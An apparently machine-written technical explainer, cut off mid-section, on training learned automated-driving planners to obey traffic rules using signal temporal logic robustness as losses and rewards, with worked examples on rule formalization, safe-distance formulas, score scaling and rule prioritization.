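# Training Driving Planners on Traffic Rules with Temporal-Logic Losses and Rewards

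## Learned driving planners and the logic used to score them

An automated vehicle's planner is the software that decides, several times a second, where the vehicle will drive over the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, a sequence of vehicle states. Engineers used to write planners by hand as explicit rules and cost functions, and some still do. Many newer planners are neural networks that learn from recordings of human driving or from practice in simulation, and these networks have no dedicated component for traffic law. One way to make them break fewer rules is to write each rule as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program can then use the formula to score any trajectory, with a positive score if the trajectory follows the rule and a negative score if it breaks it. Training can adjust the network to produce trajectories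 with higher scores.

### What a planner computes and how it learns

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) describes a fairly typical learned planner. Its inputs are the vehicle's own status, images from several cameras and point clouds from a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). It outputs one point for each time step up to a fixed horizon. Each point has three numbers, which in planners of this sort are usually two for position and one for heading. Other planners use a map and a list of nearby road users instead of raw sensor data.

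In imitation learning the network copies a demonstrator. The commonest form is behaviour cloning, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) defines as supervised learning on pairs of states and expert actions. For a planner, the states are recorded scenes and the expert is whoever was driving. The network proposes a trajectory $\hat w$, the training program compares it with the trajectory $w$ that the human drove from that scene, and the difference is the loss, for instance

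$$L(\theta) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert \hat w_t(\theta) - w_t \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The program changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next scene. There is no shortage of scenes: the nuPlan dataset, which Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, announced for this purpose, holds 1,500 hours of human driving from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore.

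Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The planner drives, usually in a simulator, and a reward function $R$ assigns a number to every transition from one state to the next. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give the standard definitions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The return of a driven trajectory $\tau$ is the sum of its rewards, $G(\tau) = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, where $s_t$ is the state and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. The learning algorithm searches for the policy $\pi$, a mapping from states to actions, with the highest expected return $J(\pi) = E[G(\tau)]$. Roughly, it alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it.

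Many recent systems combine the two methods, training a planner by imitation and then refining it with rewards. Developers add the rewards because imitation confines a planner to behaviour that somebody demonstrated, as *SimWAM* (2026) argues.

### Why neither method teaches traffic law

*TrafficSignBench* (2026), a benchmark for obedience to traffic signs, states that learned planners do not encode traffic regulations in their training objective. Any compliance arises implicitly or from a filter that discards bad trajectories afterwards. This seems right as a description of the usual practice, and the reasons differ between the two ways of training.

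An imitating planner will probably drive about as lawfully as the people in its data, who don't always follow the rules. In *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules*, Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022) analysed the Waymo Open Motion dataset, which has 103,354 twenty-second segments from six American cities. They divided each driver's distance to the vehicle in front by the distance the driver would cover in three seconds, and capped the ratio at 1. Only a little over half of the drivers kept the full three-second gap throughout, and the average ratio was 0.867. This gap is recommended but not required by law. Drivers kept strictly to the legal speed limit a little more than 60% of the time, after the researchers excluded vehicles travelling below 80% of the limit. They rarely exceeded it by a large margin.

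Violation rates depend heavily on how the rule is written. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that German drivers were below the safe distance about 8% of the time, and that about one in four lane changes cut in too close to the vehicle behind. An earlier analysis found far fewer safe-distance violations, which the 2020 paper attributes to the reaction time it added to the formula.

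Measured violation rates also depend heavily on the denominator. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, examined four datasets used to train prediction models and planners. In the nuPlan training data, 0.88% of the tracked agents crossed a solid line, and 0.01% came within 1.5 metres of a cyclist to the side. Most vehicles never pass a cyclist, so the second figure is not evidence of near-perfect compliance. The lower quartile of recorded lateral distances to cyclists was below 1.5 metres in every dataset except Lyft's, though presumably not all of these distances came from overtaking. Some apparent violations are also measurement errors. The Lyft data, for example, contain speeds near 100 metres per second and vehicles with the wrong heading. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering such data before training,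 and a network trained to imitate the unfiltered data cannot tell an offence from good driving.

A planner trained by reinforcement learning has a different problem. As Knox and colleagues observe, its reward does not account for any outcome its designers left out. If the reward only adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions, nothing in the reward trains the planner to stop at a stop sign when the junction is empty.

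Designers have put in rather little law. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found rewards for staying in the lane, penalties for speeding and for following too closely, and, in one paper, terms for right of way and for the correct lane when turning. None of the rewards enforced a speed limit strictly. They charged for speeding in proportion to the excess, and most added that charge to everything else:

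$$r = w_{1}\, r_{\text{safety}} + w_{2}\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_{3}\, r_{\text{comfort}} + w_{4}\, r_{\text{rules}} .$$

With a sum like this, enough progress can outweigh a violation. The review repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. If the planner loses one point per second of waiting and fifty points for a collision, then crashing immediately scores better than waiting for more than fifty seconds. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from demonstrations, avoids setting the weights by hand, but the demonstrations come from the same people who follow too closely, so the inferred reward can favor that behavior.

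Demonstrations and ordinary rewards are poorly suited to stating rules that extend over time, such as "stop at the line, then wait until the crossing traffic has passed". In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) cite this limitation as one of the main reasons for using formal logic in robot learning.

### Signal temporal logic

The logic that most of this work uses is signal temporal logic, or STL. Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced it in 2004 to check simulated traces of continuous systems against written requirements. Its smallest unit is the predicate, a basic condition on the scene of the form $\mu(x) > c$: some quantity computed from the state $x$ exceeds a threshold $c$. "The gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds the safe distance" is a predicate. Operators then combine predicates into formulas. "Not", "and", "or" and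 "implies" work as in ordinary logic, and the temporal operators carry a time interval $[a,b]$:

- "Always", written $\Box_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ is true at every step of the interval. A rule about following distance takes this form.
- "Eventually", $\Diamond_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, holds if $\varphi$ is true at one step or more, for instance "within five seconds the vehicle has come to a halt".
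- "Until", $\varphi\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$, holds if $\psi$ becomes true at some step of the interval and $\varphi$ holds up to then: "stand still until the light is green".

Most traffic rules have a trigger, so their formulas often use "implies". For example, $\Box(\text{same lane} \Rightarrow \text{gap kept})$ requires a gap only between vehicles in the same lane. Operators can also be nested. In a later paper, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal that, whenever a trigger rises, must drop below 1 in absolute value within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300, written $\Box(\text{trigger} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,600]}\Box_{[0,300]}\,(\lvert x\rvert < 1))$. If $x$ is the vehicle's offset from the lane centre, the same pattern could require a car to settle into its lane after a lane change.

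### Robustness: from true or false to a number

A formula that is only true or false gives a learning algorithm little to work with. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009), George Fainekos and George Pappas introduced a numerical measure for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. They begin with two signals that both satisfy the requirement "after falling below −10, rise above 10 within two time units". One satisfies it comfortably, but the other barely does, and a little noise makes it fail. They define a signal's robustness degree as the size of the disturbance it can tolerate before the formula's truth value changes. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler extended the idea to STL in 2010.

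One computes the robustness of a formula by starting with its innermost parts and working outwards. Let $\rho(\varphi, t)$ be the robustness of $\varphi$ for the trajectory from step $t$ onwards. The definitions below follow *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025), a software library for this computation. The line for "implies" comes from reading "$\varphi$ implies $\psi$" as "not $\varphi$, or $\psi$".

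| Formula | Robustness at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| $\mu(x) > c$ | $\mu(x_t) - c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| $\varphi$ implies $\psi$ | $\max(-\rho(\varphi,t),\ \rho(\psi,t))$ |
| always$_{[a,b]}$ $\varphi$ | minimum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
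| eventually$_{[a,b]}$ $\varphi$ | maximum of $\rho(\varphi,t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| $\varphi$ until$_{[a,b]}$ $\psi$ | maximum over the same $t'$ of $\min(\rho(\psi,t'),\ \text{lowest } \rho(\varphi,\cdot) \text{ from } t \text{ to } t')$ |

This example uses an invented trace of five steps. The gap margin is the distance to the car ahead minus the safe distance. The other row shows how far, in metres, the ego vehicle (the one the planner controls) has moved out of that car's lane.

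| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap margin (m) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Out of the lane (m) | −2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

"Always keep the gap" has robustness −0.6, the minimum of the first row, so the trajectory breaks the rule by 0.6 metres at the worst moment. "Eventually keep the gap" has robustness 4.0, the maximum of that row. For the conditional rule "always, if still in the lane, keep the gap", the value at each step is the larger of the two entries in the column. This gives 4.0, 2.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.0, so the rule's robustness is the minimum, 0.8. The breach at step 4 does not count under this rule because the ego vehicle had left the lane by then.

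The rule's author wanted this, but as a side effect, a trajectory that never triggers a rule scores as satisfying it, sometimes by a wide margin. Anyone who counts satisfied rules therefore also needs to know how many were active, meaning that their triggering condition was met.

The rule "keep the gap until out of the lane" scores 0.5 on the same trace. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (Lin, Li and Althoff, 2022) uses a slightly different "until", in which the first condition need not hold at the step where the second is met. This version gives 0.8. Two programs can therefore correctly give different scores for the same rule and trajectory.

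A robustness of 0.8 means that every margin in the trace could be off by any amount less than 0.8 metres and the trajectory would still satisfy the rule. This applies only to the scored trajectory at the sampled steps. Fainekos and Pappas prove that the result extends to the continuous motion if, among other conditions, the signal cannot move further between two samples than its robustness allows.

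The minimum and maximum have a drawback for training because each depends on only one time step. Smooth approximations reduce this problem. Robustness also does not determine which rule should take precedence when two conflict, so the rules need a priority order.

The same literature also uses linear temporal logic and first-order rules. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, has the same "always", "eventually" and "until" operators as STL, but its propositions are true or false at discrete steps and it has no time intervals. In this logic, the gap row above becomes true, true, true, false, true, and a shortfall of 0.6 metres counts the same as one of six metres. First-order rules add quantifiers over objects, such as "for every vehicle in the same lane, keep the gap". STL has no quantifiers, but a scene has a finite number of vehicles, so one can write the formula once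 per vehicle and take the minimum of the results.

### Training with a rule and checking with a rule

A rule score can be used in training as a loss, as a reward, or to select data. As a loss, it is added to the imitation loss, and its gradient passes back through the planned trajectory to the network's weights, so the score must be differentiable. As a reward, it is added to the sum that reinforcement learning maximises, and it need not be differentiable because the algorithm uses only its value. Kurenkov and colleagues' filtering is a crude version of such data selection. Bogdoll and colleagues mention earlier work that rated demonstrations with STL rules so that a robot learned mainly from the good ones, though only in small experiments that the researchers designed themselves.

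All of these methods apply the rule only during training. The rule influences the network's weights, but the trained network contains no copy of it and does not compute robustness on the road. Another technique is to check plans while driving. Lin and colleagues built their robustness measure into a trajectory planner that evaluates it during the drive, and they report that the planner kept the traffic rules more robustly than the human drivers in their recorded data. Such a check can reject a bad plan on the road, which training alone cannot do. However, the vehicle has to evaluate every predicate on board from current sensor data, and it needs a fallback when no plan passes. *TrafficSignBench* adds that filtering trajectories after they are generated makes the system more complex to run and can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

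Formal verification is separate from training. Manganaris and colleagues divide their survey between methods that use a specification to train a policy and methods that try to prove that a finished policy satisfies one. Successful training with a specification is not evidence that the policy provably satisfies it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop and closed-loop tests are two ways to check whether training improved a planner. An open-loop test runs the planner on recorded scenes and scores its output, which has no effect on the scenes that follow. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives in simulation or on the road, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. If it drifts thirty centimetres towards the kerb, it must plan its next move from there.

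Open-loop and closed-loop results have differed widely. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) compared the two on nuPlan, using distance to the human trajectory as the open-loop measure and quantities such as progress and collision rate as the closed-loop ones, and found a negative correlation. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) also found that imitation-trained planners do well in open loop and poorly in closed loop. It attributes this to distribution shift, in which small errors carry the vehicle into situations that were not in its training data. A hand-written car-following model did best in that paper's closed-loop tests, although the simulated traffic around it followed a similar model, which may have inflated its results. *Closing the Loop* (2025) cites several studies in which a planner's open-loop results did not reflect its closed-loop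 driving.

Those comparisons measured closeness to a human driver, not obedience to rules, so rule scores may not behave the same way. But the same mechanism applies to rule scores, since the robustness formula can score a planned trajectory as well as a driven one. In open loop, the −0.6 in the worked example would be the score of a plan evaluated against a recording of the car ahead, which would not have responded to anything the planner did.

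## Writing traffic rules so that a trajectory can be scored

Traffic law is written in prose, so someone has to translate it into a formula before robustness can be calculated. The translator decides how many metres count as a safe distance, how long an exception lasts and which rule takes priority when two conflict. A planner trained on the resulting score learns those decisions along with the law.

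### From statute to formula

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* describes traffic rules as "fuzzy and not well defined". Some of this vagueness is useful because, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues point out in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence. An automated vehicle records the traffic around it, so a program can apply a much more precise rule.

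Their 2020 paper covers German motorways. They collected passages from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary. They then restated each rule in plain language so that lawyers could check it, defined the predicates it needed, and combined the predicates into a formula. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues had already separated abstract rules from the definitions of their terms and verified the definitions with a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

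The rule on following distance has the label R_G1. Its legal basis is § 4(1) of the StVO and § 13(5) of the Convention. The German paragraph also restricts when a driver may brake, and the researchers turned that part into a separate rule, R_G2. In their plain wording, R_G1 requires the ego vehicle to keep enough distance from the vehicles ahead in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or several of them suddenly stop. If another vehicle cuts in and takes the distance away, the ego vehicle has a fixed recovery time $t_c$ to restore it, counted from the start of the cut-in. They set $t_c$ to 3 seconds. The formula is

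$$\Box\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{in front} \wedge \neg\,\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in} \wedge \mathbf{P}\,\neg\,\text{cut-in}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance kept}\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". The operators $\mathbf{O}$ ("once") and $\mathbf{P}$ ("previously") refer to the past: $\mathbf{O}_{[0,t_c]}$ to any moment in the last $t_c$ seconds, $\mathbf{P}$ to the step before. "A cut-in now and none one step earlier" picks out the moment at which a cut-in begins, so the third condition holds if this vehicle has not begun one in the last 3 seconds. A monitoring program evaluates the formula separately for every other vehicle within sensor range.

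The predicates are mostly geometric. Two vehicles are in the same lane if they share at least one lane, so a car straddling a line counts as being in both lanes. Another vehicle is in front if its rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. A vehicle is cutting in if it occupies more than one lane, including one of the ego vehicle's, and is moving across from the side.

The plain wording requires the ego vehicle to recover the distance, but the formula only switches the rule off for 3 seconds. An ego vehicle that spends two of those seconds accelerating towards the intruder does not violate the rule, provided the gap is large enough when the 3 seconds end. The exception also covers only the other driver's manoeuvre. If the ego vehicle itself changes lanes and ends up too close behind another vehicle, the rule applies immediately.

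### The safe distance in numbers

For an ego vehicle at speed $v_e$ behind a lead vehicle at speed $v_l$, Maierhofer and colleagues use

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v_e^2}{2\,|a_e|} - \frac{v_l^2}{2\,|a_l|} + v_e\, t_d ,$$

where $a_e$ and $a_l$ are the strongest braking each vehicle can manage and $t_d$ is the ego vehicle's reaction time. The first term is the ego vehicle's braking distance, the second is the lead vehicle's, and the third is the distance that the ego vehicle covers before its brakes act.

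For example, an ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a lead vehicle travelling at 25 m/s. The ego vehicle has a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and both vehicles brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle covers 9 metres before it brakes and 56.25 metres while braking, and the lead vehicle covers 39.06 metres while braking, so the safe distance is about 26.2 metres. If the actual gap is 25 metres, the predicate "safe distance kept" scores about −1.2 metres.

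That result depends on the assumed braking and reaction time. The table keeps the speeds and the 25-metre gap fixed and varies these two assumptions. The second row has the values that Maierhofer and colleagues used in their evaluation.

| Ego braking (m/s²) | Lead braking (m/s²) | Reaction time (s) | Safe distance (m) | Score of a 25 m gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0.3 | 26.2 | −1.2 |
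| 10 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 24.2 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 36.5 | −11.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 47.2 | −22.2 |

The same 25-metre gap passes in one row and fails badly in another. The third row might describe a wet road, and the fourth a human driver. A planner trained with the second row's values will follow more closely than one trained with the first's, yet each will score highly under its own values.

The formula can also produce a negative safe distance. If the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s behind a car doing 30 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the safe distance is −25.25 metres, so a gap of 2 metres scores about +27. The two cars would not collide if the lead car braked to a stop, but few passengers would find a 2-metre gap comfortable.

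### Vague words and missing exceptions

Other rules in the set needed more thresholds, which Maierhofer and colleagues list as user-defined parameters.

| Wording of the rule | Condition in the formula |
|---|---|
| Braking abruptly | Deceleration of more than 2 m/s² |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same at 30 km/h or less |
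| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the traffic flow | At least 54 km/h below the speed the vehicle could drive |
| Road wide enough for an emergency lane | At least 7 metres |

Another team can reasonably choose other values. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) use almost the same R_G1 in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, but their formula allows 2 seconds after a cut-in (ten steps of 0.2 seconds) instead of 3. Junctions require more choices of this kind. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also had to make ambiguous national rules concrete before a machine could use them, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

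Maierhofer and colleagues evaluated more than 2,500 vehicles and found that only 62.92% obeyed R_G1 throughout a recording of several seconds, even with the short reaction time of 0.3 seconds. Using the same German motorway dataset, highD, Gressenbuch and Althoff later found in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules* that vehicles violated the rule in 11.47% of time steps. The two figures are compatible because the first counts a vehicle as a violator if it breaks the rule even once.

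Exceptions are harder to handle than thresholds because nobody can list them all. Halder and colleagues give the example of a car that enters a bicycle lane to avoid a crash, and they consider it often intractable to write out every such case. When an exception is missing, the score penalises sensible driving, as happened with the original R_G2. Under that rule, braking was unnecessary if the ego vehicle kept its safe distance and its acceleration was more than 2 m/s² below that of the car ahead. If the car ahead accelerates at 1.5 m/s² while the ego vehicle keeps its safe distance and slows at 0.6 m/s², the difference is 2.1 m/s² and the ego vehicle breaks the rule. Gressenbuch and Althoff rewrote R_G2 so that braking more gently than 2 m/s² is always allowed.

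### Putting predicates on one scale

The predicates of Maierhofer and colleagues are only true or false. Gressenbuch and Althoff gave real-valued scores to the predicates in three of the rules. "Safe distance kept" is scored as the gap minus the safe distance, in metres, and "below the speed limit" as the limit minus the speed, in metres per second. The score for "in the same lane" is roughly how far sideways one of the vehicles would have to move to change whether the predicate is true.

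Robustness then takes minima and maxima over these numbers, so it compares metres with metres per second. Their score for a cut-in takes the minimum of a distance and an angle. To make such comparisons less arbitrary, they divide each quantity by a fixed bound and clip the result between −1 and 1. The bounds are 200 metres for distances along the road, 20 metres for sideways distances, 69.44 m/s for speeds, 10.5 m/s² for accelerations and π for angles.

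On this scale, the shortfall of 1.2 metres becomes −0.006, and exceeding the speed limit by 5 m/s becomes −0.072, twelve times as much. The bounds come from sensor ranges and vehicle dynamics and were not meant to express how serious an offence is, but they would act as weights in a training loss that adds the two scores. They also leave most of the scale unused. When Lin and colleagues computed the scaled same-lane score for 1,000 randomly chosen situations from highD, the values spanned only 0.47 of the available 2.

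A condition such as "the light is red" has no natural margin. One can score it +1 if true and −1 if false, but this number also needs a scale. Consider the rule "if the light is red, stay behind the line", with the distance to the line in unscaled metres. A car 6 metres past the line scores max(−1, −6) = −1, the same as a car 1 metre past it, because the constant caps the measured violation at 1.

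### Rules satisfied by an absent condition

The same thing happens with conditions that do have margins. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of −A and B, so a violation can never be scored as more severe than A's margin, and a clearly false A gives a good score whatever B is.

The effect on R_G1 is large. The next table applies Gressenbuch and Althoff's definitions and scaling to the earlier example. The ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s, the lead vehicle travels at 25 m/s, and the safe distance is 26.2 metres. Both cars are 2 metres wide and drive in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide, and no vehicle has cut in. The third column is the lowest score among the three conditions before the arrow.

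| Gap (m) | "Safe distance kept" | Weakest condition | Score of R_G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +0.019 | 0.038 | +0.019 |
| 25 | −0.006 | 0.038 | −0.006 |
| 15 | −0.056 | 0.038 | −0.038 |
| 5 | −0.106 | 0.025 | −0.025 |

Following at 5 metres scores better than following at 15. The score is constant for gaps between about 7.5 and 19 metres because the "no recent cut-in" condition sets it, and that condition depends on how well the lead car is centred in its lane. Below 7.5 metres, the "in front" condition sets the score. That condition's score is the gap, so the rule's score rises as the ego vehicle closes in. The sign is correct in every row, which is enough for monitoring. Gressenbuch and Althoff used the scores as inputs to a network that predicts other drivers' violations, and they could also supply the individual predicate scores. As a training signal for a planner, however, this formula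 would reward tailgating more than following at a moderately short gap.

If the ego vehicle moves to the middle of the neighbouring lane, R_G1 scores at least +0.038 whatever the gap. That is twice the score for staying in the lane and keeping the rule with nearly 4 metres to spare. Changing lanes may be a good response to a slow car, but it should not score higher just because it makes the rule's condition false. One remedy is to score only "safe distance kept" while the condition is true and treat the rule as inactive otherwise. Tests that count only active rules use the condition in the same way.

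Mistakes with "if… then" are easy to make even without numbers. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the vehicle is braking, then…". Under a literal reading, every vehicle that is not braking counts as braking unnecessarily and so breaks R_G2. They report that 94.93% of vehicles kept the rule, so their software presumably uses "and" instead of "if… then".

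### Model predictive robustness

Lin and colleagues object to these hand-made scores for a different reason. The same-lane score depends only on positions, so a car drifting quickly towards the lane marking gets the same value as one driving parallel to it at the same distance, although the first will soon be in another lane. Their alternative, model predictive robustness, measures how likely a predicate is to keep its current truth value over the next moments.

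To compute it, their program first checks whether the predicate is true or false now. It then draws 1,000 possible motions of the ego vehicle over the next 1.5 seconds. Each motion ends at a randomly chosen speed, sideways position and sideways velocity, and a smooth curve connects this end state to the present one. The program discards motions that the vehicle could not physically perform. For the other vehicles, it uses predicted motions or, when working on recorded data, what they really did. At each future step $\tau$, it counts the share of motions in which the predicate still has its present truth value, and it averages these shares over the $h+1$ steps from now to the horizon:

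$$P = \frac{1}{h+1}\sum_{\tau=k}^{k+h} \Pr(\text{truth value at } \tau = \text{truth value at } k).$$

Finally, it stretches $P$ over the available range:

$$\rho^{\text{MP}} = \pm\,\frac{P - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}} ,$$

with a plus sign if the predicate is true now and a minus sign if it is false. $P_{\min}$ and $P_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values in the training data, taken separately for true and false cases. For a safe distance that the vehicle currently keeps, they are 0.196 and 1. If the distance remains safe in 90% of the sampled futures, averaged over the steps, the score is (0.9 − 0.196)/0.804, or about 0.88. For a safe distance currently violated, they are 0 and 0.78, so a violation that persists in 39% of the futures scores −0.5.

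This puts every predicate on the same scale, and each new predicate needs only a true-or-false test. But unlike ordinary robustness, a score of 0.88 doesn't measure how many metres of error the trajectory can tolerate. The score also depends on how one draws the motions. Lin and colleagues' method accepts other distributions, but they draw the end states uniformly, so $P$ is closer to a share of the available manoeuvres than to the probability of what the planner will do.

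The calculation is too slow to run while driving, random sampling makes its results noisy, and the real future motions of other vehicles are not yet known. Lin and colleagues therefore precompute scores for recorded scenes and fit a Gaussian process regression to them, which predicts a new scene's score from those of similar scenes and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The regression uses only inputs from the present moment: vehicle sizes and states, distances to the lane and road edges, relative distance and speed, and the predicate's truth value. The fitted function is smooth, which helps gradient-based optimisation, and it takes less than 5 milliseconds per predicate. If a prediction has the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero.

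The regression has the truth value as one of its inputs, which helps explain why it got the sign right almost every time on held-out data, with an average precision and recall of 0.9999. In a more informative test, the joint score of the rules on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed was added to the cost function of a planner that samples trajectories and picks the collision-free one with the lowest cost. Across 100 highD scenarios, 88.23% of the planned trajectories had a higher robustness than the human driver's, compared with 53.95% when the planner used the older, hand-made scores. The average gain was similar, at 51.84% with the new scores and 48.08% with the older ones.

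However, this comparison scored each version with its own measure. The 88.23% is based on model predictive robustness and the 53.95% on the hand-made scores, so the difference does not show that the first planner broke fewer rules. Neither figure is a compliance rate, since a trajectory can be more robust than the human's while both keep the rule or both break it. Lin and colleagues add that predicates for other roads and datasets may need a new prediction model and new inputs.

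### Which rule gives way

If a broken-down car blocks the lane, the ego vehicle must either cross the line or stay where it is. The usual way to settle such conflicts is a weighted sum of violations, but several minor violations can then outweigh a major one.

Suppose a planner compares two trajectories. In the first, the car pulls out in front of another car that has priority. In the second, it waits, but touches the lane marking, brakes uncomfortably, falls behind schedule and holds up the traffic behind it. If the priority rule has a weight of 10, the four other rules have a weight of 3 each, and every violation counts as 1, the first trajectory has a penalty of 10 and the second a penalty of 12, so the planner pulls out. Raising the priority rule's weight to 13 would fix this case, but only while every violation counts as 1. If the first trajectory obstructs the other car only slightly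 and its violation counts as 0.5, its penalty is 6.5 and the planner chooses it again. Halder and colleagues add that suitable weights vary strongly from one scenario to the next and that tuning them usually requires normalised scores, which brings back the problem of scale.

Ranking the rules in a strict priority order avoids the weights. In this lexicographic comparison, the trajectory with the smaller violation of the top rule wins, and the second rule matters only if the trajectories tie on the first. Rulebooks, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, are more general because they let two rules share a rank or have no ranking between them. A rulebook might place avoiding collisions above both the speed limit and the lane rule without ranking those two. This avoids an unjustified ranking, but a trajectory that breaks only the speed limit and one that breaks only the lane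 rule may be incomparable, and the planner then needs another way to choose. Researchers have also turned rulebooks into rewards for reinforcement learning.

Under a strict order of rules, a tiny difference on a major rule can outweigh a large difference on a minor one. Halder and colleagues compare two trajectories whose violations of a major and a minor rule are (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2). The first ranks higher because its major violation is smaller by 0.001, even though its minor violation is 50 times as large. Optimising under a strict order also takes a lot of computation. The standard method minimises the violation of the top rule, then that of the second among the trajectories that are equally good on the first, and so on down the list. With real-valued violations, no single cost function can in general reproduce the order.

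Halder and colleagues get around both difficulties by rounding. They sort each rule's violation into a few bands, numbered from 0 for no violation, and give every rule its own block of binary digits in one large number. In their example of a broken-down car, collision has two levels, lack of progress has seven and leaving the lane has four. These need one, three and two binary digits, so the combined cost is

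$$s = 32\,c_{\text{collision}} + 4\,c_{\text{progress}} + c_{\text{lane}} .$$

| Trajectory | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| e | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

This is again a weighted sum, but a collision always outweighs the minor rules, because its penalty is 32 and the worst possible progress and lane penalties add up to 27. Trajectories a and b stray equally far from the lane, so ordinary robustness would give them the same score. Halder and colleagues add a term to each predicate's score for how long a violation lasts, so b scores better because it returns to the lane.

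Rounding can change which trajectory wins. Trajectory c makes slightly more progress than a and would win under the exact order, but both fall into the same progress band, so a wins on the lane rule. In a simplified problem with eight rules and 10,000 random scenarios, such errors shrank as the number of bands grew.

Across 1,750 traffic scenarios with twelve rules, optimising the combined cost took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for solving rule by rule. The rule-by-rule version also failed to find a solution in 51.3% of the scenarios, though this may partly reflect the sampling solver, which enforced the earlier results by discarding samples. Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the planner's 0.2-second time step. For training, the bands matter more than the speed. The combined cost can serve as a reward, but it is flat within each band, so a gradient-based loss would get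 no gradient there.

The method does not determine how the rules should be ranked. Halder and colleagues rank staying in the lane sixth and giving way at a junction seventh. A planner that follows their ranking will enter the junction in front of a car with priority rather than stray one band further out of its lane.

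## Turning a rule score into a loss a network can learn from

Training a network on a rule score requires the score's gradient, which measures how much the score would rise or fall if each planned position or control changed slightly. Exact robustness has a gradient almost everywhere, but this gradient reflects only a small part of the trajectory. The usual remedy is to smooth the score, but a smoothed score can incorrectly indicate whether the trajectory satisfies a rule.

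### Why the exact minimum trains poorly

In the earlier five-step trace, "always keep the gap" scored −0.6, the gap margin at step 4. Widening the gap by a centimetre at step 4 raises the score by a centimetre, but widening it at any other step doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 1 at step 4 and 0 everywhere else. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026) call this problem locality in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic*.

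They call the same effect between rules "masking". Suppose a plan falls 0.6 metres short of the safe distance and exceeds the speed limit by 0.5 m/s, and the formula joins the two rules with "and". The joint score is −0.6, and its gradient depends only on the distance. Training therefore corrects only the distance until the shortfall drops below 0.5 metres, after which it corrects only the speed.

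The harm from locality depends on what the network outputs. If it outputs positions, only the position at step 4 receives a gradient. If it outputs accelerations, the gradient reaches every earlier acceleration, because the position at step 4 depends on all of them.

### Smoothing with log-sum-exp

The commonest remedy replaces the maximum and minimum of $n$ values with

$$\widetilde{\max}(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}, \qquad \widetilde{\min}(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta x_i},$$

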